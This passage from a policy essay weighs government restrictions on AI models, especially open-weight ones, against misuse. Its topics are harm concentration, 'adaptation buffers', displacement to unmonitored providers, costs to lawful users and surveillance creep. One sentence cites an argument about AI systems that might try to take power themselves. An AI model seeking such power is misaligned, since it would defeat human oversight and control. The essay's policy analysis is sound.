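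Fake nude images are closer to the left-hand column, because many people each harm one or a few victims. A biological attack is closer to the right-hand column. Hacking is in between, because thousands of minor criminals steal passwords while a few skilled groups can shut down a hospital or a power company. The rules on nudify tools and virus design could therefore have the same effect on users but very different effects on harm.

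A rule that prevents only a small share of the harm can still be worth having. The rule in the example prevents just 11%, but that is 1,193 units of harm when determined users are so dangerous, compared with about 694 when they aren't. Comparing the rule with a government's other options is more useful than judging it by its percentage. Deterring every casual user would prevent another 297 units. Better defenses that halved the damage each determined user could do would prevent 5,000 units without deterring anyone.

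### Using the delay

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, makes a similar case for defenses in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She accepts that AI may soon help people carry out catastrophic attacks but doubts that governments can keep that ability contained indefinitely, because the cost of reaching any given level of performance falls too quickly. She compares the problem to controlling nuclear weapons if they needed less uranium every year. Inspectors could at first watch a few enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

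Toner calls the time between the first model with a dangerous ability and widespread access to that ability an "adaptation buffer". During this time, defenders know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do. She lists examples of how they could prepare, while noting that she isn't an expert in either field:

- For cyberattacks, governments could help power and water companies improve their security, encourage developers to build the newest AI abilities into defensive software, and plan how the economy would recover from a major attack.
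- For biological attacks, they could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment, watch for new outbreaks, and pay for vaccines and drugs that work against many viruses.

Much of this work doesn't require AI, and it would help against attackers who had never used a restricted model. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) also recommends reducing the harm from a given spread of AI. It argues that controlling the spread becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows.

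A government can lengthen the buffer at either end. It can delay widespread access, for example by persuading developers to hold back their weights, or it can start preparing earlier, when tests show that an ability is coming. Toner supports both. She objects to restrictions meant to keep an ability out of reach forever, but not to a limited delay.

In 2026, open-weight models lagged closed models by roughly three to eight months. Some defenses can be put in place in that time. A software company can often fix a flaw in days or weeks, though the fix protects nobody until users install it. Epoch AI's Firefox experiment showed that an open-weight model can turn a fix into an attack before users install it.

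Biological defenses take longer. The first Covid-19 vaccine authorization for general use came almost 11 months after the virus's genetic sequence was published, which was exceptionally fast. In eight months, a country can buy masks but can't rebuild its system for detecting diseases. If a restriction extended the lag to 18 months, defenders could do considerably more, provided they already had the money and staff to start.

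Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* presents the lag as less of a problem, arguing that if the closed models are well-behaved, they will have about six months to warn people about dangerous open ones, prepare for the danger and work out a strategy. That argument is about AI systems that might try to take power themselves, which Toner explicitly leaves out of hers because people have no experience of adapting to them. When the attackers are human, she worries that the buffer could be too short. Someone might also find a technique that suddenly makes models already in public hands much better at hacking, with almost no warning.

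Delay does little good if nobody uses the extra time. A government that restricts a model and then waits will face the same attackers, with better tools, a few months later.

### Displacement

Critics argue that a leaky restriction can make things worse by pushing people to places nobody monitors. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) expects that limiting access to open-weight models without offering an alternative would move users to informal channels, foreign cloud companies and providers outside Western rules. Activity that can now be partly audited would become almost invisible.

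The evidence for this is suggestive but weak. Gomes cites a 2025 Gartner survey in which 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders suspected or had evidence that employees were using public AI tools their organizations had prohibited. That shows how often people break such rules, but not how many obey them. The survey also concerns workplace bans on hosted services, and such bans are easier to ignore than a criminal law. Gomes's other main example, a network that smuggled at least $160 million of Nvidia chips in 2024 and 2025, also shows that a rule leaked but not how much it stopped.

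The effect of a leaky restriction also depends on where users go. If American hosts dropped Kimi K3, some customers would move to Claude or GPT, whose developers watch closely for misuse. Others would find another way to use Kimi. People with something to hide would probably choose the option with the least supervision. A restriction could therefore improve oversight of ordinary customers while making dangerous ones harder to see. A download ban would sacrifice less oversight, because nobody was supervising private copies.

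Gomes would keep people in supervised settings by offering cheap, monitored cloud computing and by building checks into new AI chips. The chips could record large training runs and would have to pass regular compliance checks. This might work for new data centers, but chips already in use could run downloaded models for years without these checks.

### Burdens on people who obey

Restrictions that leak fall most heavily on the people who least intend harm, because they are the most likely to obey. The Fifth Circuit described how the plaintiffs in the Tornado Cash case had used the cryptocurrency mixer. Tyler Almeida used it to donate anonymously to Ukraine's war effort because he feared that Russian hackers would target him. Kevin Vitale turned to it after someone linked his cryptocurrency activity to his home address. The court also noted that nearly a quarter of the funds sent to mixers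 in 2022 were tied to money laundering, so most of the money had no known connection to it.

Even a small burden can outweigh the benefit if enough people bear it. Suppose the rule in the worked example also harms each of 100,000 lawful users by a hundredth of a unit, perhaps because they have to pay for a worse model. Their total loss of 1,000 units is more than the 694 units of harm the rule prevents when every wrongdoer is equally dangerous, but less than the 1,193 it prevents when a few are extremely dangerous.

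Some of those lawful users live in countries with little AI hardware. Gomes cites research that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered AI chips. Smaller open-weight models that run on ordinary servers let governments and companies elsewhere use AI without sending their data abroad. A US restriction could take that option away from people who had no vote on it. They would lose much less if it covered only the largest models, since few of them have the hardware to run those.

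### False security and growing surveillance

A ban can also mislead officials into thinking they have solved a problem. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention against biological weapons and secretly ran an enormous program to make them. The treaty seemed to other countries to have ended the danger, and there were no inspections that could have revealed the program.

*Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* argues that the convention probably still greatly reduced the importance of biological weapons, because almost no state would admit to having them and scientists could not openly work on them. This is a good argument for rules that leak, although it depends on shame as much as on enforcement. Respectable companies and researchers would probably avoid a banned AI model for similar reasons. An anonymous criminal wouldn't care, so a government would still need defenses against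 people who ignored the ban.

Each leak also gives officials a reason to ask for more power. If people download a banned model from abroad, officials may propose blocking foreign sites, then restricting VPNs, then making cloud companies inspect their customers' work. Toner expects any serious attempt to keep everyone from obtaining a given AI capability to become more invasive and less effective as the necessary hardware gets cheaper. Once a dangerous model could run on a gaming computer, officials would have to monitor what people run at home to enforce a ban.

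The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* compares controlling AI models with controlling nuclear weapons. Keeping nuclear weapons from spreading took an international inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, although the weapons depend on enriched uranium, a bottleneck that AI models lack. Controlling AI models could therefore take at least as much effort and achieve less. However, this is a stronger objection to searching private computers than to regulating a few hosting companies, which requires no surveillance of people at home.

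An expiry date would limit how far a restriction could grow. New York's pause on data center permits, for example, lasts at most a year. If a government restricts a model to give defenders time, it can specify what work they need to do and how long it should take. Officials who wanted an extension would then have to show what the defenders had done in that time.
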